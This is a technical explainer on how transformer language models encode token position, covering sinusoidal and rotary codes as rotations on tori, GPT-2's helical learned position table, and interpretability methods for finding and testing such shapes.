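# How transformers encode token position as curves, spirals and tori in their hidden states

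## What position means inside a transformer, and what it means for it to have a shape

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Those probabilities depend heavily on word order, but attention, the operation that lets one token influence another, has no order built into it. Either the designers supply each token's position, or the network has to infer it. Either way, position becomes a pattern in the vectors that the network computes. When researchers plot these vectors for positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, the points often trace a spiral or another curve instead of a straight line.

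### Tokens, hidden states and attention

Suppose the sentence "the cat chased the dog." is split into six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The transformer first looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the token's hidden state. The layers then run in sequence, each computing an update from the current hidden states and adding it to them, so after any layer a hidden state is the starting vector plus all the updates so far. Interpretability researchers also call the hidden state the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state after the last layer.

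The two parts of a layer are a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, and a set of attention heads, which carry information between tokens. A head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. To update "chased", the head takes the inner product of the query at "chased" with the key at every token, which gives one score per token. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by one more matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state of "chased". The query and key matrices affect the scores only through their product, so researchers usually study that product, the QK matrix, which takes two hidden states and gives a score.

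None of these steps uses a token's position, so a plain transformer treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words. If "cat" and "dog" swap places, every head still computes the same scores between the same pairs of words. The hidden state of "cat" is therefore the same whether the cat is chasing or being chased, and adding more layers does not change this. *Position Information in Transformers* (Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze, 2021) gives a short proof that reordering the input vectors reorders the output vectors in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged.

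Most language models break this symmetry with a causal mask, which sets the weight from each token to all later tokens to zero. They need the mask because they learn by predicting the next token, so training has to hide later tokens from earlier ones. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that attention with this mask is sensitive to order. In the example, order takes two layers to affect the full stop. In the first layer, the full stop averages over all six tokens, and that average is the same whichever animal does the chasing. But "chased" averages over "the cat chased" in one sentence and "the dog chased" in the other, so its hidden state now differs between the two. In the second layer, the full stop averages over these hidden states, so its own can differ too.

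The causal mask separates earlier tokens from later ones but does not give a fine measure of distance, as Li (2026) notes in *Position Encoding in Transformers*. With training, models can apparently learn finer position information from it. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) trained small transformers with a mask and no other source of position to reverse strings of digits, or to find where a digit first occurs in a string. Most of the models got above 90% accuracy.

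### Absolute and relative position

A token's absolute position is its index counted from the start of the text. Relative position, or offset, is the distance between two tokens. In a sentence with "cat" at position 2 and "dog" at position 5, the offset is 3. Dufter and colleagues show why the distinction matters by putting "Suddenly," in front of such a sentence. If the comma counts as a token, "cat" moves to 4 and "dog" to 7, but the offset is still 3 and the meaning has hardly changed.

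Much of grammar works this way, and a model that relies too much on absolute position does worse when the same sentence is numbered differently. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) tested models trained with absolute positions on sentences whose numbering began at a later index. Performance dropped noticeably across model families and sizes, even though the words and their order were unchanged.

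A task needs absolute position when it names a place in the text, such as "give the seventh token". *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) left such requests out of its copying experiments because most frontier models receive no absolute position, which makes the requests very hard for them. People rarely count from the start of the whole text. They ask for offsets from a landmark, such as the third item of a list or the second-to-last line of a function. To wrap text at a fixed width, a model must track another such offset, the number of characters since the last line break.

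Offsets from a landmark also vary in difficulty. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models for the nth letter of a 20-letter list, with no reasoning before the answer. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was right 83.9% of the time when n was counted from the start and 16.1% when it was counted from the end, although the model could report the length of a list without error. Reasoning first helped larger models a lot. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's accuracy rose from 63% to 94% across the retrieval tasks.

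Subtracting one token's absolute position from another's gives the offset between them, which is their relative position. A model that stores absolute position can therefore also work out relative position, provided that an attention head can do the subtraction. The head compares two tokens only through an inner product, so whether it can do so depends heavily on the form in which position is stored.

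There are four main ways for a model to get position in the first place:

- The original transformer of 2017 adds fixed waves to the starting vectors, sine and cosine values at many frequencies that depend only on the token's index.
- GPT-2 has a learned table with one vector for each index up to a maximum length, and adds the matching vector to each token at the start.
- Llama and most other open models of recent years use rotary encoding, which turns each query and key through angles proportional to the token's index, so that position affects their inner product only as an offset.
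- Some models get nothing but the causal mask.

Sinusoidal encodings and learned position embeddings add absolute position to the hidden state before the first layer. Rotary encoding acts only on the queries and keys inside the attention heads, so it doesn't directly change the hidden state. Llama models use rotary encoding, so if their hidden states contain absolute position, the layers must have computed it.

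Not all real models fit neatly into the four. BLOOM, an open multilingual model, subtracts from the attention score a penalty that grows with distance. According to Li's survey, open models have mostly settled on rotary encoding since 2022, but several newer ones mix schemes across layers. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) lists Command R7B and SmolLM3 among the models in which some layers have no position encoding. Kimi K3 has none in any layer that attends to the full text. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso et al., 2026) explains that layers of another type, placed between these, blend nearby tokens together, and that the resulting similarity between neighbours can serve as a measure of distance.

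### Lines, circles, helices and tori

A hidden state with 1,000 numbers is a point in 1,000-dimensional space. Its location depends mostly on content (which word it is, what the text is about), so researchers who want to see position usually average the content away. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, take the mean hidden state at each position over thousands of texts and subtract the overall mean, which leaves one average vector per position. The shape of position is the shape these points form when followed in order.

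The simplest candidate is a line, where every step moves the point a bit further in the same direction. But with a line, an attention head could favour early tokens or late ones, but not single out the tokens around position 50. This is because, for a fixed query, the head's score is (leaving normalisation aside) a weighted sum of the numbers in the other token's hidden state, and along a line that sum can only rise or only fall.

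On a circle, the point moves through a fixed angle at each step. A head can now favour any part of the circle, but positions one full turn apart land on the same spot. The curve can avoid this by also moving in another direction as it turns, which makes a helix, or by changing its radius, which makes a flat spiral. The other remedy is to use several circles, with the point moving around each at a different speed. The combined state then has one angle per circle, and the set of all possible combinations of angles is a torus. With two circles, this is the surface of a doughnut.

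The angles of a clock's hour and minute hands together specify a point on a torus. The hands do not move independently, so most combinations of angles never occur, and over twelve hours the hands trace a single curve that winds around the surface. Similarly, the points for a single counter, such as token position, lie on a torus but form only a curve there. To cover the surface, a model would need two quantities that vary independently.

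Mathematicians call smooth shapes of this kind manifolds, and each has two kinds of dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of quantities needed to locate a point on the shape. The embedding dimension is the number of dimensions in the smallest flat subspace that holds the whole shape. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) explain the difference with a ring in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, a paper about brain recordings. One angle locates any point on a ring, so its intrinsic dimension is one. A flat ring fits in a plane, so its embedding dimension is two, but a warped ring may need three dimensions or more. A corkscrew has intrinsic dimension one and embedding dimension three. A torus made of two flat circles has intrinsic dimension two and embedding dimension four, two for each circle.

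A curve that represents position can bend through many more dimensions than its intrinsic dimension. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, tracks the number of characters in the current line. The count is a single quantity, so its curve has intrinsic dimension one. But the average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 bend through six dimensions, which together account for 95% of their variance. Gurnee and colleagues see this as a compromise. Giving each of the 150 counts its own direction would be wasteful, and putting them all on a straight line would crowd them too closely to keep them apart. A curve that ripples through a few dimensions keeps nearby counts distinguishable while taking up little space.

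### Finding a shape and testing whether the model uses it

We cannot plot a thousand dimensions directly, so the first step is usually principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. A plot of the first two or three directions often makes a spiral visible. The technique is much older than transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace its use on the hidden states of a neural network to work by Jeffrey Elman in 1991. The number of directions needed to capture a chosen share of the variance is an estimate of the embedding dimension, and it depends on the share chosen. It does not give the intrinsic dimension.

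To use a linear probe, a researcher first picks a quantity, such as position, and then fits a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state to predict it. If the prediction works on new texts, the hidden state contains the quantity in a form that is easy to extract. This doesn't show that the model stores the quantity along a straight line. A linear probe predicts the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), although the vectors lie on a twisting curve. Similarly, distance along a corkscrew's axis tracks position on the corkscrew but doesn't reveal its turns.

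Researchers can find sparse features without guessing in advance which quantity to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or a related method, learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is a feature that is active on a small share of inputs, and researchers then work out what those inputs have in common. Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features and found ten that respond to the character count, each over its own range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The features mark points along the curve, and because their ranges overlap, the two or three active ones together indicate a point between them.

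PCA, probes and sparse features describe what is in the hidden states, but to find out how the model uses it, researchers have to change the hidden states. In an ablation, they remove part of a hidden state, such as the component in the six-dimensional subspace of the character count, and let the rest of the computation run. A sensible control is to remove a random subspace of the same size. In patching, they replace part of a hidden state with its value on another input. In the example sentence, they could subtract the average position vector for position 2 from the hidden state of "cat" and add the one for position 4. If attention heads then treat "cat" as though it were two places later, they are using the position vector.

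Both steps are necessary because information can be present without being used. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows this in a transformer that counts objects in images. In its final layers, linear probes on the parts of the image that contain objects recovered the total count with more than 90% accuracy, yet patching those parts did not change the output. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but patching a single object could change the model's answer from 1 to 2. A spiral in a PCA plot could likewise have no effect on the model's output.

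Interventions can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a patch can produce the expected output through components that are dormant in normal operation. Even a sound patch shows only that the model uses the information in a certain subspace, not whether the bends in the curve matter. To show that they do, one needs to find a part of the network whose computation depends on the bends, such as an attention head whose QK matrix rotates one curve to align with another.

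## Sinusoidal and rotary codes: position as angles on a torus

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network designed for translation. In its position code, moving along the text is exactly a rotation. The network adds a position vector to each token's starting vector. The position vectors come from a fixed formula, so we can work out their shape, and what an attention head could read from them, without training a model.

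### One circle per frequency

The code has d numbers (512 in the original model), which form d/2 pairs. For the token at position p, pair i consists of

sin(ωᵢp) and cos(ωᵢp), where ωᵢ = 1 / 10000^(2i/d)

and i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. The frequency ωᵢ is the angle, in radians, by which the pair advances with each token. The fastest pair advances by one radian per token, so it comes back to its start after about 6.3 tokens. Each later pair is slower than the one before by the same factor, and the slowest needs roughly 60,000 tokens.

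The sine and cosine of an angle are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. Each sine-cosine pair therefore places the position on its own circle, and the whole code works like a clock with 256 hands. All possible settings of the hands form a torus with intrinsic dimension 256 and embedding dimension 512. As on an ordinary clock, the hands do not move independently, so the positions in a text lie on a single curve that winds around the torus.

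The fastest circle separates neighbouring tokens well, but its angle completes almost exactly seven turns in 44 tokens, so positions 10 and 54 land about one degree apart on it. Slower circles separate those two positions easily, although their angles barely change from one token to the next.

### Why a shift is a rotation

Suppose we move k tokens along the text. On circle i the angle grows from ωᵢp to ωᵢp + ωᵢk, and the added part, ωᵢk, is the same wherever we started. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives the consequence from the school identities for sums of angles:

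cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

With a = ωᵢp and b = ωᵢk, the new coordinates are weighted sums of the old ones, and the weights depend on k but not on p. So for each offset k, a single matrix Rₖ rotates circle i by the angle ωᵢk and takes the code of any position p to the code of position p + k. Vaswani and colleagues chose sine waves because they hypothesised that this property would make it easy for the model to learn to attend by relative position.

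Now take the inner product of the codes for positions m and n. Circle i contributes cos(ωᵢm)cos(ωᵢn) + sin(ωᵢm)sin(ωᵢn), which equals cos(ωᵢ(m − n)). Adding up the circles gives

code(m) · code(n) = Σᵢ cos(ωᵢ(m − n))

and only the offset is left. This is the exact sense in which one subspace can hold both absolute and relative position. One code by itself gives the angles, and hence the absolute position. The inner product of two codes depends only on how far apart they are.

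An attention head can use the subspace to attend to a fixed position or to a fixed offset from the current token. If its query is always the code of position 50, the score for a token at position n is Σᵢ cos(ωᵢ(n − 50)), which is highest at position 50. A code on a straight line could not single out position 50 this way. If the query is the code of the current token's position m and the QK matrix contains Rₖ, the score is Σᵢ cos(ωᵢ(m − n − k)), which is highest for the token k places back, wherever the current token is.

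### An example with two circles

For example, a code might have two circles, with periods of 4 and 6 tokens. Each token adds 90° to the first angle and 60° to the second. At position 3 the angles are 270° and 180°. At position 5 they are 90° (after a full turn) and 300°. The angles have changed by 180° and 120°, so the inner product of the two positions' codes is cos(π) + cos(2π/3) = −1 − 0.5 = −1.5.

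The angles are quite different at positions 10 and 12. They are 180° and 240° at position 10, and both 0° at position 12. But they have again advanced by 180° and 120°, so the inner product is again −1.5.

Both angles return to their starting values after 12 tokens, so the code identifies position only modulo 12, and positions 1 and 13 have the same code. The first circle has 4 possible angles and the second has 6, which makes 24 combinations, but only 12 occur. For example, the first angle is never 90° when the second is 0°, because the position would have to be both odd and a multiple of 6. A third circle with a period of 5 would extend the range to 60 positions.

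The inner products for the first few offsets are:

| Offset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The inner product depends only on the offset, but different offsets can give the same value. Offsets of 1, 4 and 5 all give 0.5, and "two back" gives the same value as "two ahead" because a cosine is the same for an angle and its negative. A head can solve both problems by including the rotation R₂ in its QK matrix. The token two places back then scores 2, and no other token in the same stretch of 12 scores more than 0.5. The token two places ahead scores 0.5 because it is four steps from the target position, two places back.

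### What training makes of the sinusoidal code

In a real model, an attention head receives the sum of a content vector and a position code. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits the resulting score into four terms: content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. The sum of cosines can appear only in the position-with-position term, and whether it does depends on the QK matrix. On a single circle, any matrix is a scaled rotation plus a scaled reflection. The rotation gives a cosine of ωᵢ(m − n) with a constant phase shift, but the reflection gives a cosine of ωᵢ(m + n), which changes when every token moves by the same number of positions. The sinusoidal code therefore allows the model to use relative position but doesn't force it to, and the model has to learn the rotations during training.

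In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, training that begins with rotations continues to use rotations. They study attention-only transformers on tasks such as recalling which token followed an earlier appearance of the current one. The data consist of short blocks of tokens, each given random starting angles to imitate an unknown amount of irrelevant text between blocks.

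They argue from symmetry. Adding the same amounts to all the starting angles rotates the position subspace, and the rotated data are as likely as the original. Let M be the matrix that takes each position's code to that of the position before it. M also rotates each circle, and two rotations of the same circle give the same result in either order. So if the positional part of every QK matrix is a mixture of powers of M ("same position", "one back", "two back" and so on), rotating the subspace changes neither the attention scores nor the loss. The average gradient must then have the same symmetry, so a step of gradient descent leads from one such mixture to another.

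When Musat and colleagues trained a two-layer model, the QK matrix in the first layer lined up with M, which makes the head attend to the previous token. Training reached such mixtures in their experiments, but they did not prove that it does so from an arbitrary start. The proof also assumes that content and position lie at right angles and that the value matrices are fixed. Finally, it assumes that the starting angle is random for each circle separately, so the training data cover the whole torus, whereas the positions of a real document stay on one curve and always begin at the same point. The theorem therefore explains why rotations are the natural solution when no absolute position is special, but it does not predict what a model will learn from documents in which some positions are special.

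*The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (Lu and Guo, 2023) is an early study of what happens to the position code inside a network trained on real sentences. Lu and Guo trained a small transformer on about 52,000 Portuguese–English sentence pairs. It had 128-dimensional hidden states, four encoder layers to read the Portuguese and four decoder layers to write the English. They first applied PCA to the raw sinusoidal codes of the first 80 positions. The points formed an arch, with the variance spread over many directions. The arch is unsurprising because 46 of the 64 circles need more than 80 tokens for a full turn and so contribute only an arc.

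They then averaged the hidden states at each position over 1,000 random sentences. After the encoder, the averages formed a helix, and three directions now held most of the variance. They found another three-dimensional helix in the decoder's second layer, but the decoder's final output was an arch again.

Lu and Guo also offer a reason for the shape. If the inner product of two position vectors depends only on their offset, then a shift along the text must act as a rotation, and repeating that rotation traces a curve made of circles. They treat the helix as a limiting case, because a very large, slow circle is almost a straight line over a short text, and combining it with a fast circle gives something like a corkscrew. This reasoning fits what they saw, but their evidence comes from one small network, and they did not change any hidden states to test whether the model depended on the helix.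 They also suggest that confining position to three dimensions leaves the other 125 free for meaning and grammar, which is plausible but untested.

### Rotary encoding

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) derives its position code from the requirement that attention scores depend on position only through the offset. A query and a key with two numbers each are arrows in a plane, and their inner product depends on their lengths and the angle between them. The simplest choice is to let position change only the angles, by adding φ(m) to the angle of a query at position m and φ(n) to the angle of a key at position n. The difference φ(m) − φ(n) may depend only on m − n, so φ has to grow by the same amount, θ, at every step. The solution is φ(m) = mθ, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position.

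For longer vectors, rotary encoding splits the query and key into pairs of numbers and turns each pair at its own speed. The speeds are the same geometric series as in the sinusoidal code, from one radian per token down to about 1/10,000. If a pair of the query has length |q|, the matching pair of the key has length |k|, and the key was ahead of the query by an angle δ before the rotation, the pair contributes

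|q| |k| cos(θ(m − n) − δ)

to the score. With both lengths equal to 1 and δ equal to 0, summing over the pairs gives exactly the inner product of two sinusoidal codes. But here the lengths and δ come from the content of the two tokens, so content decides which offsets score highly and how much each circle counts.

Because the sinusoidal code is part of the hidden state, every later layer can read, copy or overwrite it. Rotary encoding adds nothing to the hidden state and instead rotates the queries and keys inside each attention head. If the key were the same at every position before rotation, the rotated keys would trace a curve on a torus, but that torus exists only while the head computes its scores, so PCA on the hidden states would not find it.

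Rotary encoding also seems to affect which heads process position. Gu and colleagues trained six-layer models to judge the distance between two trigger words, and the rotary model learned fastest and reached the highest test accuracy. It relied almost entirely on one head in the first layer. Removing that head's output lowered accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head's output made little difference. They attribute this concentration to the way rotary encoding multiplies content by position instead of adding the two.

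### How trained models use fast and slow circles

Su and colleagues argued that their choice of speeds makes scores fade with distance, which is desirable if distant words matter less. They proved that an upper bound on the score tends to fall as the offset grows. In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) doubted that this explains the method's success. The fading appears when the query and key point the same way before rotation. If they don't, the score can rise with distance, and for any query and any chosen distance, some key scores highest at exactly that distance. With random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance.

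They then measured the lengths of the query and key in each pair in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, since a pair in which both are short can add little to the score. The fast circles mattered mainly in a few heads that attend by position alone, such as one in the first layer that always attends to the previous token. Such a head can give every token nearly the same key and use that key, turned back by one step, as the query. After the rotary rotation, the query lines up with the key one place back. On the fastest circle, the keys on either side of that one are already a full radian out of line. On the slowest, a key has to be about 10,000 tokens away to be that far out of line, so slow circles are useless for picking out a neighbour.

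Most of the length, however, was in the slow circles. Barbero and colleagues suspected that Gemma uses these for meaning because position hardly affects them. To test this, they trained 2-billion-parameter models without rotation in the slowest quarter of the pairs, those that take more than 6,000 tokens to complete a turn. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia text and hardly changed on a second dataset (6.443 to 6.442). Those rotations were evidently unnecessary at a context length of 8,000 tokens, but the gain from removing them was small.

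Later work supports the view that fast and slow circles do different jobs, though researchers disagree about why. Urrutia (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, found that a head's frequencies closely match whether it attends by position or by token identity. On tasks that needed only one of these kinds of attention, limiting which frequencies the heads could use controlled how well the model did. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) examined heads that retrieve a fact from far back in the text, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Zeroing the slow pairs in these heads made recall collapse, but zeroing the fast pairs did not.

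Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, object to calling the slow circles semantic, because a slow circle still encodes position on a coarser scale. In their account, faster circles give finer resolution over a shorter range. As the distance between two tokens grows, their points on a circle move apart until they are separated by half a turn, then move closer again. If the useful information lies within W tokens, the best circle is the fastest one that makes no more than half a turn over that distance, so its frequency is π/W.

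To test this, they trained a two-layer model on noisy sequences in which a hidden value stayed constant over blocks of a set length. The task was always to predict the token 16 places back, while the block length varied from 32 to 2,048. With longer blocks, the model used slower circles. Its average frequency times the block length was about 3.02, close to the predicted π. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which heads with wider attention windows need lower frequencies.

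The retrieval experiment can't settle this dispute, because a head that fetches distant facts would need slow circles on either account, whether because they are insensitive to position or because their range is long enough. The block experiment is better controlled and shows that the data alone can shift a model's frequencies, but it used a tiny model and artificial data. It seems clear that the speeds inherited from 2017 are not the best available. *LeRoPE* (2026) made the speeds learnable, which added 32 parameters per model, and this beat fixed speeds at every size from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters.

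### Longer inputs than in training

If a rotary head's score depends only on content and offset, a rule such as "look three tokens back" should work at any sequence length. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) tested this in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* with a one-layer, one-head model that had to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one. They trained it on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and evaluated it on sequences of up to 48. When the target was one place back, both the rotary version and a version with a learned position table were perfect within the training range. At 48 tokens, the rotary version got 83% right and the table version about 7%, where guessing would give 5%. The table version's accuracy had fallen to that level as soon as the sequences were longer than any in training.

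In every run and at every length, the rotary head gave its highest average weight to the correct offset. It had learned much the same method as Gemma's previous-token head. With the target three places back, the average query and the average key had a cosine similarity of −0.40, which rose to 0.87 when the key was rotated back by three steps. Accuracy declined on longer sequences because the weights must sum to one and every extra token receives a small share, leaving less for the target.

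The table fails for the more basic reason that training never updates the vectors for positions beyond 16. Those vectors contain nothing about the task, and the head keeps attending to some position within the trained range. Stretching the trained table to cover longer inputs did not help. The rotary version also did better in a two-layer model with four heads per layer, scoring 100% at length 48 while the table version scored 37%.

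The offset identity does not by itself ensure that a model works on longer sequences. When Singh and colleagues removed the step that turns attention scores into weights summing to one, the rotary model still learned the task but scored only 7% at length 48. Its attention scores still depended on the offset, but it had learned a rule that fit the offsets seen in training and failed on larger ones. Large rotary models also get worse beyond their training length. A common remedy, position interpolation, slows the rotation on every circle by the same factor, so that, for example, a distance of 2,000 tokens produces the angles that 1,000 tokens did in training. According to Wu and colleagues' analysis, this should work when long texts are roughly stretched versions of short ones, which they find is approximately true of natural language, and should fail when the relevant distances stay the same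 as texts get longer.

The learned table's failure does not apply to the sinusoidal code, which uses a formula to give every position a vector, however long the text. A learned table has no formula, and its design does not require circles, but the position vectors in GPT-2's learned table still form a helix.

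## The spiral in GPT-2's learned position table

GPT-2 gets position information from a learned table of 1,024 vectors, one for each position in its longest possible input. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 numbers. These numbers start out random and training can change each one separately, so nothing in the design makes the vectors for neighbouring positions similar or places them on a smooth curve.

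GPT-2 learned to arrange its positions in something like a coil. A human designer might have put them on a straight line instead, by reserving one of the 768 numbers for a counter. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) credits the coil finding to Adam Scherlis, who wrote about it in 2022, and Adam Yedidia, who described the table as a helix in 2023.

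### A helix with loose ends

The first three principal components of GPT-2 small's position table explain about 90% of its variance. Plotted on these components, the positions form a helix from one end of the table to the other. Of nine GPT-2 models, four trained by OpenAI and five by Stanford, eight have a clear helix. The helix is faint in the ninth, OpenAI's GPT-2 XL.

The helices in Stanford's models have more loops and are shakier than those in OpenAI's, and three directions capture less of their variance. Stanford trained on OpenWebText, a public dataset, while OpenAI used a private one, but it is not clear that this explains the differences.

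In OpenAI's models, the helix is irregular at the earliest positions. Leaving out the first 100 positions removes the irregularity, and three directions then capture substantially more of the variance, so the early positions must lie partly in other directions. They are also further apart than later ones, which should make the first few tokens of a text easier to distinguish. In Stanford's models, leaving out the first 100 positions makes little difference.

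The pattern extends beyond three directions. Ning and colleagues averaged the hidden states in the middle layers of GPT-2 Large at each position and plotted every pair of the first six principal components. All 15 plots showed a clear pattern across positions.

Because of the helix, plotting one of the 768 numbers against position often gives a rough wave, which is how a coil looks from the side. The similarity between two position vectors also falls with distance and then rises again, because the curve comes back near its earlier path after a full turn. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, found this oscillation in every size of GPT-2, so even XL's table is periodic.

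The first and last positions, 0 and 1,023, lie well away from the curve. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured how much the numbers within each position vector of GPT-2 small vary. This variation is nearly constant along the table, except that it is exceptionally high at position 0 and very low at 1,023.

They connect the high value with the first token's role as an attention sink, a token that heads give weight to regardless of its content. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) adds that the first position's key tends to point the same way as the query bias, a fixed vector that a head adds to every query. The keys of the other positions tend to point away from this bias.

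The last position probably received no useful training. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so at position 1,023 there is no next token to predict and no later token to attend to it. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* describes the same pattern in a much smaller network, whose table is also a helix and whose last position sits near the origin of the PCA plot. That network has no feed-forward layers, so a helix does not require them.

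### How position stays apart from content

GPT-2 adds the position vector to the token vector, but the two remain mostly distinguishable because position and content lie in different directions. Otherwise, the sum for "cat" at position 3 might be close to the sum for "apple" at position 6, and later layers could not easily separate them.

About 30 directions capture nearly all of GPT-2 small's position table. The token vectors spread over many more, and the directions that position uses most are largely those where tokens vary least. The strongest position directions are concentrated in about 40 of the 768 coordinates, so the separation is visible even in the raw numbers. Adding the token and position vectors is therefore almost like concatenating them.

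Position still overlaps a little with the strongest token direction. This probably comes from the average token vector, which is large and lies partly in the coordinates that position uses. Such an overlap would do little harm, because the average shifts every position by the same amount.

*Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) connects this separation with the length of the position vectors. In GPT-2 small, medium and large, the length varies only moderately after the first 100 positions. This matters because layer normalisation rescales each hidden state to a standard size before a layer processes it.

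Suppose a token has vector t and its position has vector p. After normalisation, the token's contribution is roughly t divided by the length of t + p. If the two vectors are at right angles, Pythagoras gives

|t + p| = √(|t|² + |p|²)

If |p| is the same at every position, so is the token's contribution. If |p| grew along the text, the same token would contribute less at later positions. The token and position vectors are close enough to perpendicular for this to work, because the largest cosine similarity Gibson found between them was 0.15, for an unusual token. Even if those two vectors had equal lengths, the formula would be off by only about 7%.

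One sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features learned to reconstruct the hidden states that enter GPT-2 small's first layer. These states are convenient to study because each is just a token vector plus a position vector from the table, and researchers can test every combination. Only about 50 of the features respond to position. Most of these are active over a range of positions, much like the character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and together they cover the 128 positions in the autoencoder's training texts.

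There are fewer features than positions because neighbouring position vectors are so similar that a separate feature for each would be wasteful. A list of 50 ranges is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show that the ranges are arranged in space as a helix.

The autoencoder also fails badly after position 128. Its position features respond to late positions as though they were much earlier ones, and its content features activate on the wrong tokens. For example, a feature for arrows such as "->" also activates on the fragment "leep" late in a text. The reconstruction is worse than a random vector of similar length. The later position vectors point in directions that were absent from the autoencoder's training data, so it reconstructs them from features with nearby directions.

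### Why neighbouring positions end up close together

Song and Zhong remark that there is no obvious reason to expect smooth waves in a learned table. The waves also have more of their strength at low frequencies than those of the original sinusoidal code. The simplest of several partial explanations accounts only for the smoothness. A token 40 places back is useful in nearly the same way as one 41 places back, so training pushes their position vectors in similar directions.

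Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, tracked the position vectors of a model with 89 million parameters and a 256-token context as it trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Neighbouring vectors were unrelated at the start and became correlated over two passes through the data, though they remained much rougher than sinusoidal codes.

BERT, a model from Google that fills in missing words, has a noisier position table than GPT-2, especially beyond position 128 (*positional encoding visualization*, 2022). BERT's developers used 128-token sequences for 90% of the training steps and full-length sequences of 512 tokens for the rest, so the vectors for later positions had much less training. We would expect this pattern if training gradually makes the table smoother.

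Similar use explains why the table forms a continuous curve, but a line, an arch or an irregular wiggle would be just as continuous.

Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, tries to derive more of the shape from word statistics. Each position has its own distribution of words. For example, "The" is often the first word of an English sentence but rarely the fifth. Cirrincione measures the difference between two positions by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if their word distributions are identical and √2 if they have no words in common. In the ideal table, the distance between two position vectors would equal the Hellinger distance between their word distributions.

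Suppose this distance depends only on the offset. Each row in a table of all the distances is then roughly the previous row shifted by one place. If the shift were exact and wrapped round at the ends, the table's eigenvectors would be sine and cosine waves, so the best position vectors are approximately sinusoidal. For the same reason, PCA can produce waves from any smoothly changing sequence, so a wavy plot alone is not evidence that the model needs waves.

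However, the derivation does not settle whether the curve should bend. Elsewhere in the paper, Cirrincione argues from a similar assumption that the best table is close to a straight line. The answer depends on how the distance between points grows with the offset between their positions. The points fit on a line if the distance is proportional to the offset, but the curve has to bend into other directions if the distance levels off, so that positions 100 apart are hardly more different than positions 50 apart.

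Cirrincione also proves that, at the best possible setting of the table, no two positions share a vector. If two positions did, moving the copies slightly apart in opposite directions would lower the loss, so the setting could not be the best. The proof assumes that different positions contain different words on average, that swapping two positions makes predictions worse, and that the QK matrix does not erase the difference between the average words. The result reveals little about the table's shape, because random vectors are distinct too. In the BERT model that Cirrincione trained from scratch, the two closest vectors were 0.70 apart at the start and stayed about that far apart throughout training.

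A further conjecture, which does concern shape, holds that if word distributions differ more at larger distances, then position vectors should also be further apart at larger distances. Cirrincione proves this only for a simplified form of training in which the attention weights barely change. He tested it by comparing triples of positions in BERT, using word statistics from a collection of film-review sentences. The more distant position had the closer vector in 25.4% of cases, compared with about 50% for random vectors. The same happened almost as often, in 22.0% of cases, with the vectors constructed to fit the word statistics.

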